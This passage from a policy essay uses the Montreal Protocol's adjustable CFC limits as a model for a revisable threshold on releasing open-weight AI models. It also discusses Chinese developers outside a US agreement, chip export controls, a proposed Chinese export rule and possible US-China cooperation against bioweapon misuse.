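According to the paper, temporary promises are more likely to work. If a rival is unsure how dangerous the other side will become, or expects to catch up, partial reassurance may be enough. Restriction advocates are in a similar position when defences are being developed. They need openness advocates to keep their word only until those defences are ready, which is much easier to secure than a permanent promise.

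### The treaty that tightened itself

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, an agreement to protect the ozone layer, shows how well an adjustable rule can work. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light, and chemicals called CFCs, then common in refrigerators and aerosols, were destroying it. Before the evidence was complete, governments first agreed to halve CFC use in stages by the end of the century and to keep reviewing the limits.

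Article 6 of the protocol requires a review at least every four years. Advisory expert panels report before each review. Scientists assess the ozone layer and the effects of its loss, while a separate technical panel tells governments which substitutes exist and what they cost.

Article 2 lets governments change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment, which also binds the countries that voted against it. Since a change agreed in 1990, that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

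Governments soon used the procedure. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries, with exemptions for essential uses. Developing countries got more time and a fund to help them pay for the change. The parties also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

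A law on open models could copy the procedure. A technical panel would report regularly on tests and defences, and a majority of each camp's representatives would have to approve any change to the threshold. But the ozone treaty's limits mostly became stricter, as evidence of harm grew and substitutes became cheaper. An AI threshold may need to loosen as defences improve, and tighten when models can bypass them in new ways. Requiring both camps to agree could then leave a bad threshold in place.

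Substitutes for CFCs made the chemical industry much easier to persuade. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in 1975 to stop if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. In early March 1988, it told US senators that the science did not yet justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a major scientific review found ozone losses over populated northern regions, it announced that it would phase them out. DuPont thus kept its if-then commitment 13 years after making it, when it was already developing replacements that it could sell. A company that publishes open models has no obvious replacement for the weights it would have to withhold, since paid access to a hosted model is a different business.

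The small number of producers helped too. Governments could deal with a few large chemical companies and count what their factories made. They could also catch cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than expected. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The illegal production delayed the recovery of the ozone layer a little. A single illegal release of a dangerous model would be easy to notice, but enforcement afterwards would not get the weights back.

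### Developers outside the agreement

No American bargain binds the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models. Restricting access to a dangerous ability resembles controlling nuclear weapons in some ways, but model weights are files that anyone can copy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls depend on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Even with that bottleneck, they have required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

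Export controls therefore work mainly before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the clearest example. Toner thinks chip controls can reduce the number of developers able to build the huge clusters needed for the most advanced models, but cannot stop someone from running a published model on eight chips in a basement. Chip controls might delay the next dangerous open model, but they would not affect copies of one already released.

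On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and gives other open-source exports a simpler licence. The ministry said preventing misuse was one of its aims and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

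The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can control what is already public. The simpler licence may be more important, because it could let officials stop a new open model before its release. It is unclear which models they would block. They might block one to keep an advantage over the United States and approve one that would help terrorists, or they might approve the first and block the second.

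An American agreement needs a rule for what happens if a comparable foreign model is already public. The escape clauses in company policies deal with a similar problem. Painter thought these clauses needed much more detail about what a company must do when it uses one, such as how to press for government action and keep the public informed.

The independent judge could make such an exception harder to abuse. Anyone can download an open model, so the judge could run the same test on Chinese and American models without asking their developers. The law could then lift a restriction only for American models that scored no higher than the highest-scoring public model. This would spare American developers a ban that protected nobody, but it would let the least careful developer in the world set the limit for everyone else. Preparing defences does not have this weakness, because defences help no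 matter who publishes the model.

The United States and China may still be able to cooperate on a narrow point, since neither government wants terrorists to have a biological weapon. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a dialogue that began in 2019 consider whether the two countries could work together against this kind of misuse. The governments would not have to agree about openness in general. If each used its own controls to hold back models that failed a similar test, defenders would gain time even without a treaty.
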